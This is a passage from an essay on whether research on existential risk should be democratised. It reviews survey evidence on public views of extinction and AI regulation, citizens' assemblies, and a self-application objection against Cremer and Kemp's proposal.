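| Version of the question | Britain: uniquely bad | United States: uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
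| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about the plain wording. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people whose top cause was reducing existential risk, mostly through effective altruist channels. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking under the plain wording, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny, but the difference from the public is large enough to support Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field starts from an unusual view.

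The public's view was easy to change, however. In a blog post, Schubert (2019) called it "relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about the subject. He and his colleagues suggest that people who reflected more might agree with the field. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but the test involves solving short puzzles alone, which is very different from arguing with other citizens. In the last version of the question, the researchers also told people that the future would be wonderful, which is one of the things in dispute. When they asked 183 Americans what they expected if humanity survived, the average answer was that the future would be about as good as the present.

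The same 183 people were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, with an average of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Total utilitarians would say it clearly does. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, describes the opposite intuition, that creating a new person within a certain range of well-being is in itself neither good nor bad. He thinks many people share this intuition in some form.

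Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied this more thoroughly in *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), with nine experiments and 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which is closer to total utilitarianism than Cremer and Kemp might expect. But they also cared about average happiness, which total utilitarians ignore. They preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else, which raised the average. Participants gave more weight to total happiness when prompted to reflect. The public therefore seems to share parts of the field's moral outlook but not the whole theory.

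### How much priority people give it

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked what people would do about the danger of extinction. They surveyed several online samples in the United States between 2022 and 2024, and one of 143 people in China. In each country, about two-thirds or more said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

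The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent at 15 per cent. A survey of 80 specialists had found a median of 6 per cent. So the public and the specialists don't seem to disagree much about the size of the risk. But many people struggle with probabilities, and in an earlier survey only 3.1 per cent of respondents expected extinction within a hundred years.

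They disagree more about what the probability of extinction implies. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Anyone who accepts the $10^{16}$ argument would set the threshold at a tiny fraction of either figure.

When asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different sample of 251 Americans ranked extinction risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The ranking is the better guide to how people would divide a budget, because respondents had to choose between priorities.

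People are also badly informed about current spending. The median respondent thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on preventing extinction and should spend 11 per cent. Ord estimated that actual spending was less than 0.001 per cent, so the median guess was at least 2,000 times too high. The 11 per cent is far more than Ord has proposed. It suggests that the public doesn't think the subject a waste of money, though it would be rash to treat it as a mandate.

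Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the destruction of a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the other half did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value calculations also left priorities unchanged, though the training reduced people's median estimate of the risk from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

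Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be firmer than people's views on Parfit's question, but add that people may care more about present suffering, or doubt that anyone knows which measures would work. Another reason for caution is that the control groups in their two experiments averaged +0.54 and −0.68 on a scale from −3 (put the other issues first) to +3 (put extinction first). Both experiments took place in early 2023, but asked the questions in a different order.

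### Nuclear strikes and AI

Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject policies that might kill huge numbers of people. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found less reassuring evidence in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that began with an Iranian attack on a US ship. The United States could either continue with a ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force Iran to surrender.

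About 56 per cent preferred to drop the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent did when it would kill two million. In both versions, about six in ten said they would approve if the president had already ordered the strike.

Most of these respondents would presumably have refused to kill a billion people for the sake of an intergalactic utopia. But governments are more likely to face choices like the one Sagan and Valentino described, which would harm foreigners to benefit people at home. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that most Americans think it wrong to target civilians, and that support for bombing falls when the interviewer raises international law first. This makes Sagan and Valentino's result less alarming as a measure of settled opinion, but a president who wanted public support for a strike would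 choose the wording and probably wouldn't begin with international law.

The public looks more cautious about AI. YouGov polls in 2025 found that roughly four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans consider government regulation urgent, but that they don't agree on what to regulate first. In Britain, *UK Compass* reports strong support for more active regulation among 2,774 adults.

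These figures fit poorly with both Cremer and Kemp's fear that the public has to restrain a field determined to build advanced technology and the fear that the public ignores AI. Many people seem to want AI companies to slow down, as some existential risk scholars do. But pollsters rarely ask what people would give up for this, a weakness these polls share with the question about extinction by itself. Someone can therefore favour a slower pace without having considered that it might delay a cancer drug or let China take the lead.

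### Who people think should decide

In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether various systems would be a good way to govern their own. It repeated the question in 24 countries in 2023. In the later survey, the median shares calling each system good were:

- 77 per cent for a democracy in which elected representatives make the laws
- 70 per cent for one in which citizens vote directly on major national issues
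- 58 per cent for a system in which experts, instead of elected officials, decide what they think is best for the country

The 2017 medians were 78, 66 and 49 per cent. Support for expert rule may have grown, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries, so the medians alone can't prove it.

People judged each system separately and could approve of all of them. In a country that matched the 2023 medians, at least $70 + 58 - 100 = 28$ per cent would approve of both citizens deciding by direct vote and experts deciding instead of politicians. Some of them may approve of both because they distrust politicians and would try almost anything else. We also don't know which experts the respondents had in mind, and a person picturing doctors and engineers might be less keen on moral philosophers. Still, a majority for expert rule is awkward for anyone who wants to democratise expert judgement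 because the people should decide, and the next section considers how awkward it is.

Citizens' assemblies have broad support when they add to existing institutions. When Pew surveyed Britain, France, Germany and the United States in late 2020, roughly three-quarters or more in each country thought it important for the government to create assemblies that debate issues and recommend laws. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that support for assemblies chosen by lot in 15 Western European countries was strongest among less educated people, those who felt less politically competent and those who disliked elites. Support also depended partly on whether people expected the assembly to reach the conclusions they wanted, so people who favor assemblies now may reject them after a result they dislike.

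One assembly directly considered who should hold power. University College London's Constitution Unit chose 67 people at random to reflect the British voting-age population, including its political attitudes, and they met for six weekends in late 2021. According to *Landmark report shows UK citizens are 'deeply concerned' about their democracy* (2022), they wanted to move power from the government to parliament and the courts, and to give the public a stronger voice, both directly and through its representatives. One member, a retired petrochemicals worker, wanted an assembly before every really important law. The members may favour assemblies more than the public does, because they had just spent six weekends in one and people who think assemblies are pointless are less likely to join.

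People who feel unheard don't necessarily demand citizens' assemblies. The Living Library reports a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Yet Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records that a petition for a national assembly on AI whose recommendations would bind the government closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. Most people had probably never heard of the petition, so it is weak evidence of low demand, but it certainly doesn't show a popular movement. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

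### What happens when citizens deliberate

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the usual example of a successful citizens' assembly. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and the final decision went to a referendum in 2018, in which about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had come close to predicting what the public would accept.

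Climate assemblies have proposed much more than governments have adopted. In 2020, the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members later rated the government's treatment of their proposals at about 3 out of 10 on average.

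In *Citizens Call for Sufficiency and Regulation* (2023), Jonas Lage and colleagues compared the recommendations of European climate assemblies with national energy and climate plans. The citizens were much more willing to use regulation and to ask people to consume less. This supports Cremer and Kemp's hope that deliberating citizens would take long-term dangers seriously. But climate change was already familiar and its effects were visible, which isn't true of most extinction risks.

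Deliberative polls make changes of opinion easier to see, because organisers ask the same questions before and after discussion. In 2021, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford brought together 962 Americans to discuss climate and energy. Opinions shifted significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that such polls are really interactive surveys, because the participants don't write proposals together. He also notes that the wave of citizens' assemblies is mainly European and mostly about climate, and that senior American decision-makers showed little interest in such proposals under both Trump and Biden.

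Organisers have started holding similar events on AI. Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026) describe a case book of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI, though many kinds of exercise are looser than an assembly. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people in 2024. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the conclusions of a Swiss assembly held in November 2025, along with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Hardly any organisers seem to have made human extinction the main subject, so Halstead's guess about what randomly chosen citizens would fund remains untested.

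Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, observes that most existing assemblies only advise and have no executive power. Even their good recommendations therefore depend on someone else to act on them. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* similarly argues that many advocates treat public governance of AI as a cure-all without giving it clear mechanisms or authority.

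### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Institute has its own proposal for connecting experts with the public. The Odyssean Institute's *The Odyssean Process* describes a combination of expert judgement, computer modelling and public deliberation, which is meant to correct a "democratic deficit in civilisational risk mitigation". It works roughly like this:

1. Experts carry out a "horizon scan", in which they look for emerging dangers, trends and important uncertainties.
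2. About 100 citizens study the results and work out their values, possible solutions and what they are unsure about.
3. The citizens and the organisers use "decision making under deep uncertainty" to develop policies that meet several of the citizens' aims.

The method in the third step suits problems for which nobody can give reliable probabilities. Engineers planning a sea wall would normally build for the most likely sea level. Under deep uncertainty, they would test several designs against thousands of possible futures and choose one that does tolerably well in most of them and can be raised later. For AI, citizens might say they want to avoid mass deaths, keep their privacy and still get new medicines, and modellers could look for rules that do reasonably well on all three in many futures.

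This fits existential risk better than a vote on a probability would, because it gives citizens the questions of value and leaves much of the factual work to specialists. The weak point is the horizon scan, because citizens start from whatever the experts noticed. The institute explains in an online discussion of *The Odyssean Process* that the scan's results go to the 100 citizens. One critic questioned the heavy reliance on expert judgement, because research suggests that good reasoning predicts accurate forecasts better than specialist knowledge does. The institute wants a broad and diverse set of experts, and repeated rounds of expert judgement, modelling and public deliberation. The extra rounds can correct the experts' omissions only if citizens can add dangers to the agenda.

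The Odyssean Institute is running the first full test. It held foresight exercises on AI risk with experts in February 2026, and expects its National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom to conclude in November. It has not yet published the assembly's results, and because it hopes to sell the method, it is not the best organisation to evaluate it.

### Who asks, who briefs and who stays at home

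Whoever writes an assembly's question makes part of the decision. The British parliament's climate assembly of 2020 considered how to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and its members couldn't recommend dropping the target. Meta held a deliberative poll in 2023 with more than 1,500 people in four countries, mainly about how chatbots should behave. The poll wasn't about whether the company should build more powerful AI. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a public dialogue for the British government about the skills people will need. These are reasonable questions, but a government that asks only how people should adapt to AI won't find out whether they want it.

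Some organisers let outsiders influence the agenda. *The Democratic Odyssey* (Ross, Nicolaidis and Dobler, 2025) describes a travelling European assembly, unrelated to the Odyssean Process, that held an open consultation on its own remit. However, people who answer open consultations tend to be activists and enthusiasts.

Briefings matter at least as much, especially on extinction. In Schubert and colleagues' British sample, a few sentences about long-term consequences raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 50 per cent, and an assembly's briefing pack contains far more than a few sentences. Leaving out the long-term consequences would also influence people, so no version is neutral. The best remedy is probably to let opposing sides write separate briefings and question each other in front of the members.

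*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a riskier design, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how AI models should behave, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one. Members would first have three months of training, with materials compiled by AI experts in government and industry. AI companies would therefore help to train the council that is meant to control their products.

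Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. The organisers of the British climate assembly wrote to 30,000 addresses and got fewer than 1,800 positive replies, or about 6 per cent. They then selected members to match the population on age, education and several other characteristics, but matching corrects only for what the organisers measure. Suppose half of a country trusts experts, and that 8 per cent of those people accept an invitation but only 2 per cent of the rest do. Of 10,000 people invited, 400 who trust experts and 100 who don't would volunteer. An assembly drawn from them could have the right mix of ages and regions even though 80 per cent of its members trust experts.

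Organisers can reduce this bias by asking about the attitude directly. The British climate assembly matched its members to the public's level of concern about climate change, and the Constitution Unit matched on political attitudes. Paying members and providing childcare also helps people who couldn't otherwise attend, but none of these measures recruits people who are sure that the assembly is a trick.

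Some events called assemblies don't choose their members by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* (2026) describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in March 2026, where 99 representatives of Scottish and British public life discussed AI. One of its recommendations was a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation may be good, but it came from the kind of people governments already consult.

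### Representing the world

In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue that power over AI is global and that national regulation can't keep up with it. They want a global citizens' assembly, and report that one was being set up, initially to focus on climate.

A trial run took place before the UN climate conference of 2021. The organisers of the Global Assembly drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates near each one. A second lottery chose the members. Such a group has about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. Britain has roughly 0.85 per cent of the world's population, so the chance that a purely random group of 100 contains nobody from Britain is

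$$(1 - 0.0085)^{100} \approx 0.43.$$

Most countries have fewer people than Britain and would usually have no member in the assembly. This is fair to individuals, but governments may disagree, and a treaty needs their cooperation. Members would also need interpreters, and some would go home to countries that punish people for criticising official policy.

The Living Library lists other options, including a series of dialogues around the world, online methods and adding questions about AI to deliberations on other subjects. World Wide Views held a series of dialogues in 2015, when about 10,000 people in 76 countries discussed the same climate questions on the same day. This format lets far more people take part, and in their own languages, but people in different countries never have to answer each other. The Democratic Odyssey tried to keep contact between people from different countries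 by moving between three European cities and meeting online. Alonso, Gaiba and colleagues (2026) evaluate it as a possible complement to the European Parliament, which can pass laws. A global assembly on AI would have no world parliament to advise and would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments separately.

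## Whether the critics meet their own standard

Cremer and Kemp think that people who disagree about humanity's future should deliberate before anyone acts on one group's values, but their proposal rests on values that some people reject. The self-application objection is that rebuilding the field on a disputed ideal of democracy may be just as undemocratic as building it on a disputed moral theory, if no one else is asked in either case.

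### The objection in steps

Nobody seems to have published the objection as a full argument against Cremer and Kemp, and the closest published criticism is about other people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines proposals to let the public decide which values AI systems should follow. It notes that supporters of these proposals don't always explain whether they think rule by experts would have worse results, such as more inequality, or that imposing experts' values on people is wrong whatever the results. They also don't always consider how defenders of epistocracy could reply. The paper doesn't accuse anyone of being undemocratic, and it goes on to look for the most promising arguments for democracy.

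Cremer and Kemp state their reasons, only some of which depend on results, but they say little about the replies.

The self-application objection itself has to be reconstructed, and a fair version would be:

1. On a matter that affects everyone, it is undemocratic to rely on a disputed view without inclusive deliberation.
2. Existential risk affects everyone, and the view that research on it should be more democratic is in dispute.
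3. Cremer and Kemp relied on that view without inclusive deliberation.
4. Therefore, their reliance on it was undemocratic.

In the post announcing their paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that their case for democracy was "heavily contested" during drafting, although they thought a great deal of evidence supported it. They had chosen many of the draft's readers because they expected disagreement, so the readers' objections don't show how common such doubts are. But Brennan had already published similar doubts, and Porter and Gibbons have since published more.

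It is less clear that Cremer and Kemp accept the general principle in the first step. In their best-known statement of it, they condemn tying the field to a rare belief with powerful champions. "Disputed" covers much more than that, since somebody disputes almost every view about politics. Under the principle as stated, nearly everyone who writes about pandemics or nuclear weapons would be at fault. Anyone who based the objection on the narrower principle would need to show that Cremer and Kemp are powerful too. They described themselves as early-career researchers, and their publisher still listed Cremer as a doctoral student when the book version came out in 2024.

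Other passages come closer to the broad principle. Cremer and Kemp write that nobody should assume the risks of Bostrom's surveillance proposal are acceptable "without a deliberation between different moral views". They also want the field to ask who gets to propose recommendations, as well as who gets to choose between them. Neither remark depends on how rare a view is, so the objection is fair to only some of what they wrote.

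It also treats three complaints as one, though each needs different evidence: that the paper leaves out opposing work on democracy, that few people share its ideal, and that nobody put its proposals to the public.

### How Cremer and Kemp wrote the paper

The version that Cremer and Kemp posted in December 2021 was the twenty-eighth. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and the pair had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. Journals typically use two or three referees, so this review was unusually thorough.

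Cremer wrote that the pair had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Many readers in the effective altruism movement disagreed politely and improved the arguments. Others accused the pair of bad intentions. Some said that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or that the movement already contained many ways of thinking, and Cremer says the same people then tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared offending funders. The pair considered publishing anonymously. In their experience, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

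This is one side's account, and the reviews aren't public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had seen a draft, commented only to deny writing under a pseudonym. He hadn't read the final version but imagined it was much better. According to Cremer, he had called the paper polemical and advised the authors both to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives, which she thought were opposite requests.

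The review partly met the standard of Cohen's ideal procedure, since it was reasoned and included opponents. It wasn't free if some reviewers tried to block the paper to please donors, though that would be the reviewers' fault and would support Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the field. It also wasn't equal, because Cremer and Kemp picked the reviewers and kept the last word. Authors normally do, but Cremer and Kemp presumably wouldn't call it inclusive deliberation if a minister consulted twenty advisers of his own choosing, half of them critics.

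Twenty-eight drafts show persistence, but without the earlier ones nobody can tell whether the objections to democracy changed anything.

### The missing opponents

Cremer and Kemp's 2021 paper has 130 references, and its theory of democracy comes mainly from two books by Landemore and from Hong and Page. It doesn't cite Brennan, Thompson or the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes about economics mostly point the same way and so don't cancel out. It also doesn't cite Estlund, Christiano or Waldron, whose defenses of democracy don't depend on Hong and Page's model and could have helped Cremer and Kemp.

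The democracy section does acknowledge that democracies prevent famine but not malnutrition, and that many people complain citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. But these concessions are about particular policies, and none addresses the argument that voters are too ignorant or biased to judge complex risks.

The paper's own rule is that if scholars exclude certain views, "the arguments for doing so must be compelling". In context, the rule is about humanity's views of its future, so applying it to a bibliography stretches it. Leaving Brennan out of a paper doesn't stop him from publishing or voting, so the omission is a fault of scholarship rather than of democracy. It is still serious, because the authors claim that democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right path, and a reader can't assess this claim without knowing the main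 reasons to doubt it.

The lack of a reply is partly excusable. Landemore's *Democratic Reason*, which the paper cites, discusses Caplan at length, so readers could find an answer there. But the book first appeared before Thompson's critique and so doesn't address it. Porter and Gibbons's article came out in 2024, too late for a paper written in 2021 to answer. Cremer and Kemp's book version appeared in September 2024, but its democracy section is almost word for word the same and doesn't reply to any critic of democracy.

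Cremer's reply to the commenter Rubi makes the omission harder to excuse. Rubi had asked whether none of the more than 20 reviewers had made the case for differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer answered that critics should read her and Kemp's paper somewhat like a research agenda, which lists open questions and takes sides on only a few. That is a reasonable way to write about differential technological development. But she named democratising policy recommendations as one of the points on which the paper does take a clear position, and an author who takes a position should answer the best-known objections to it.

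She also complained that reviewers had demanded far more proof for democracy than the field demands for its own orthodoxies, such as choosing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. She may well be right. If so, the field should ask for more evidence for those orthodoxies, but it wouldn't follow that a case for democracy needs less.

### Whether people share the ideal

Democracy is popular in general, but no large survey seems to have measured support for the much more specific idea that citizens should approve recommendations on existential risk before governments act on them. Cremer and Kemp say that theoretical work in the field should be paired with, and constrained by, studies of what people think. In their own section on democracy, they cite surveys about nuclear weapons and climate policy, but none about who people think should decide.

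The Pew surveys make this gap awkward, because in the median country a majority called rule by experts a good system. This is a real problem for anyone who thinks policy should simply follow public preferences, since the public may prefer to let experts decide. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks people are entitled to an equal say. A person can have a right without wanting to use it, and citizens who share power equally may hand some of it to experts, as the British Parliament did with interest rates.

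A majority couldn't permanently give its power to experts on the same grounds. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. The majority would be doing something worse, since it would also give away the votes of everyone who had opposed the change and everyone born later.

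So Cremer and Kemp can consistently reject permanent expert rule even if most people want it, but temporary expert rule is harder for them to reject. Suppose a citizens' assembly heard the evidence, decided that existential risk was too technical for ordinary people, and asked a group of Oxford philosophers to set policy for ten years, subject to recall. If the wider public approved, the critics would have to accept that the people they had criticised would have a good deal of influence.

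A more basic problem with the complaint that few people share the critics' ideal is that most people may reject every option. Suppose 40 per cent of a country want parliament to decide how far to restrict dangerous research, 35 per cent want an agency of scientists to decide, and 25 per cent want a citizens' assembly to decide. Most people reject each procedure, and most would probably reject leaving the research unregulated too. If it were undemocratic to rely on any view that most people reject, all these options could be ruled out, and a standard that rules out every option can't be right. The fact that most people reject a view therefore can't by itself make it undemocratic to hold or defend it, which helps transhumanists in the same way as it helps Cremer and Kemp.

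### Nobody asked the public

Cremer and Kemp never put their proposals to a citizens' assembly or any other deliberative body drawn from the public. The comments on the Effective Altruism Forum came after they posted the paper, and from a small, unusual group of readers.

Cremer and Kemp might answer that their rule covers only policies for reducing risk, and that a proposal about who should decide isn't one of these. But they write that democracy must be central to efforts to prevent catastrophes, and they defend it partly as a "fail-safe". On their account, democratising the field is itself a way to reduce risk. They also tell scholars to consider the worst their suggestions could lead to and to submit proposed interventions to democratic oversight. Democratisation could go badly if, for example, an assembly cut funding for a dull but effective programme to monitor new viruses. This makes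 the lack of public deliberation the strongest of the three complaints.

The charge is weaker than it looks because a proposal has to exist before an assembly can discuss it, so publishing one can't break the rule. A government or large funder would break it by adopting the plan without consulting anyone, but nobody has adopted the plan. In 2021 the proposals were untested rather than illegitimate, though the authors could still have said that their own plan needed the public's approval as much as Bostrom's did.

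### Deciding how to decide

Another problem is that somebody would have to choose a procedure for asking the public about the plan. A majority vote of all adults, an assembly of 100 people and a panel of scientists might give different answers, and each has supporters.

Philosophers call this a regress, and the best-known dispute over it is between Christiano and Waldron. Waldron would settle disagreements about justice by majority vote. In *Waldron on Law and Disagreement* (2000), Christiano pointed out that people also disagree about procedures. Some citizens think courts should have the last word on rights, and others think educated people should have extra votes. If disagreement about justice is a reason to put it to a vote, disagreement about procedures seems to be a reason to vote on those too. People may then disagree about how to hold that second vote, and so on without end.

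Waldron could say that political equality is too important to depend on a vote. But someone could say the same about freedom of religion, and ask a court to protect it from the majority. Waldron's case against such courts relies heavily on people's disagreement about rights. If he exempts one disputed principle from the vote, he needs a reason not to exempt others.

Waldron saw this difficulty, and remarked in *Law and Disagreement* that disagreement seems to go all the way down. Part of his answer is that every system has the problem. Unless appeals continue for ever, some person or body has the final say, and therefore judges whether its own view is acceptable. A supreme court that upholds its own power to strike down laws is in no better position than a parliament that upholds majority rule, and its judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote. This is a good reply to people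 who think courts escape the problem, but it shows only that someone must have the final say. A committee of experts could make the same argument in its own defence.

Waldron can add that procedures are special because a society can live for decades without agreeing on a theory of justice, but it can't pass a single law without some way of passing laws. That seems right, and it explains why people need to settle on a procedure. But choosing equal votes over unequal ones takes a further premise about what people owe each other. Christiano openly supplies one, which is that people have a claim to public treatment as equals that doesn't depend on a vote.

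Economists have studied the more modest question of whether a voting rule would survive a vote held under that same rule. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call such a rule self-stable in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). Suppose that 60 members of an assembly of 100 want future decisions to require a two-thirds majority, and 40 want a simple majority. If the assembly starts with simple majority rule, the 60 vote it out. Changing the two-thirds rule then takes 67 votes, so the 40 can't restore simple majority rule, and they would still fail if their number later grew to 66.

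Self-stability matters in practice because a rule without it may not last, but it is poor evidence that a rule is legitimate. Dictatorship is also self-stable, since a dictator who could choose any procedure would choose dictatorship. For the same reason, an assembly's endorsement of assemblies would do little to show that they are legitimate.

Cremer and Kemp therefore need to stop the regress with a moral claim, and their argument that humanity's future is a communal project suggests that everyone is equally entitled to help shape it. Many people would find this claim more attractive than total utilitarianism, but some reject it, and the critics rely on it before anyone has voted. So they can't object to other scholars merely for relying on a disputed moral claim. They need an argument that theirs is a better basis for decisions that bind everyone, and they could have found one in Christiano's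 work.

### When a principle fails its own test

Public reason, the demand that power be justified by reasons all reasonable people can accept, faces a similar difficulty. Steven Wall asked in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002) whether the principle meets its own standard. Many thoughtful people reject it. A utilitarian may think a law is legitimate if it does enough good, and a religious believer may think the state should act on the truth whether or not others accept it. If these people are reasonable, the principle isn't acceptable to all reasonable people, and a state that based its use of power on the principle would violate that principle.

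Defenders of the principle could reply that it applies to laws and not to itself. Wall wasn't satisfied with this kind of answer. The usual reason for justifying laws to people is respect for their judgement, and the principle determines which laws they must live under. Someone who loses a law he wanted because of a principle he rejects can ask why respect for his judgement doesn't extend to the principle.

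Estlund instead accepts that the principle applies to itself and says that it passes, because a justification has to be acceptable only to people with qualified points of view, and they accept the principle. He admits that consistency alone can't justify the principle. A sect could pass the same test by declaring that only its own members are qualified and that they all accept this rule. Estlund therefore holds that the principle must be true as well as acceptable to qualified people. This avoids the contradiction, but a theory meant to avoid relying on disputed truths now relies on at least one.

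Later writers have argued about how serious that problem is. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong counts as reasonable only people who already accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. He uses public reason to work out what these people can justify to each other, and doesn't try to convert anyone else. Franz Mang replied in *Public Reason Can Be Reasonably Rejected* (2017) that Quong, Estlund and others are wrong to put the principle beyond reasonable disagreement. Mang seems to be right if "reasonable" has its ordinary meaning. Quong can keep his special meaning, but then calling an opponent unreasonable only means that the opponent disagrees about the starting point.

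Cremer and Kemp could follow Estlund and define inclusive deliberation as deliberation among people who accept one another as equals. An epistocrat's objection to equal power would then not count. But they have said that excluding a view requires compelling arguments, and this definition would exclude the epistocrat's view without an argument.

The critics' standard is easier to meet than the one Wall attacked. Public reason requires that every reasonable person be able to accept the result, so one reasonable opponent is enough to defeat a proposal. Inclusive deliberation requires only that people with differing views can take part on equal terms, and they may settle any remaining disagreement by a vote. A proposal to democratise risk policy could go through such a process and pass with some votes against it. The critics' principle isn't self-defeating in Wall's sense, because its supporters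 could follow it, although they haven't yet done so.

### Proposals and power

The simplest defence of Cremer and Kemp, and one that works, is that they only made a proposal. They coerced nobody and controlled no budget, and anyone who disliked their paper could ignore it or write another. Most theories of legitimacy concern laws and commands, so under them two academics need no mandate to argue for citizens' assemblies.

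The excuse that making a proposal isn't an exercise of power works equally well for most of the critics' targets. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an article and Ord's *The Precipice* is a book, and readers can ignore both. If proposing a worldwide network of assemblies isn't an exercise of power, neither is proposing a worldwide network of cameras, even if the cameras are a much worse idea. Cremer and Kemp rejected this excuse in advance, citing the field's growing influence. They can't reject it for Ord and use it themselves unless they can show a relevant difference.

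One obvious difference between the two sides is influence. A prime minister had mentioned Ord, who also co-wrote *Future Proof* (2021), a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for British policymakers. Cremer and Kemp had no comparable influence. If the need for public scrutiny grows with influence, the same rule can lead to different verdicts on the two sides. A journal article needs no approval, but a private briefing to ministers needs more openness so that other people can respond to it. When a donor pays for most of the advice a government hears, the public has a much stronger claim to a say, even if each report is harmless.

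This rule seems fair, but it changes the charge. It largely clears philosophers of blame for what they write, even when they propose things most people would hate, and directs the complaint at funders, lobbyists and officials. It could also apply to the critics one day. In her announcement, Cremer called for breaking up the big funding bodies. If a billionaire had read it, agreed and closed his foundation, dozens of researchers would have lost their jobs without any deliberation.

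Some people think that making proposals is a kind of power, because whoever writes the options limits what others can choose. Cremer and Kemp lean towards this view when they ask who gets to put forward recommendations. It holds for an assembly's organisers, who set its question, but much less for an author, since a paper proposing one option doesn't remove any others. If the critics insist that all proposing is power, they lose the simplest defence of their own paper, which is that it only makes proposals.

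### Referees and players

Cremer and Kemp can also argue that democracy is a procedure for deciding which future to aim for, whereas total utilitarianism already specifies one. An assembly could even choose the techno-utopian future after hearing the arguments. On this defence, relying on democracy imposes less on people who disagree than relying on a moral theory does.

Much of this is true. A transhumanist who loses a vote can try again next year, and losing doesn't imply that his values are wrong. But the procedure isn't neutral between everyone. Giving all living adults equal power conflicts with the views of epistocrats and of people who think religious authorities should rule. It also gives future people no votes, which has some influence on the outcome and matters a great deal to longtermists.

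Ord could use the same defence for his Long Reflection, which Cremer and Kemp criticised for depending on a hidden moral view. Equal power over decisions also depends on a moral view, though a less hidden one, because its supporters usually say openly that they value equality. The distinction between procedures and views therefore makes the critics' position less intrusive than total utilitarianism, but not neutral.

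### A default that people can revise

A related defence treats democracy as a default. People have to start somewhere, and democracy has the advantage that they can use it to correct both its decisions and its rules. In her reply to critics, Lafont similarly says that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether institutions let citizens reopen the question and keep examining it, not on whether the decision is correct. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib had suggested to her that people can dispute even the procedure's safeguards while using it, and Lafont says her own view works the same way.

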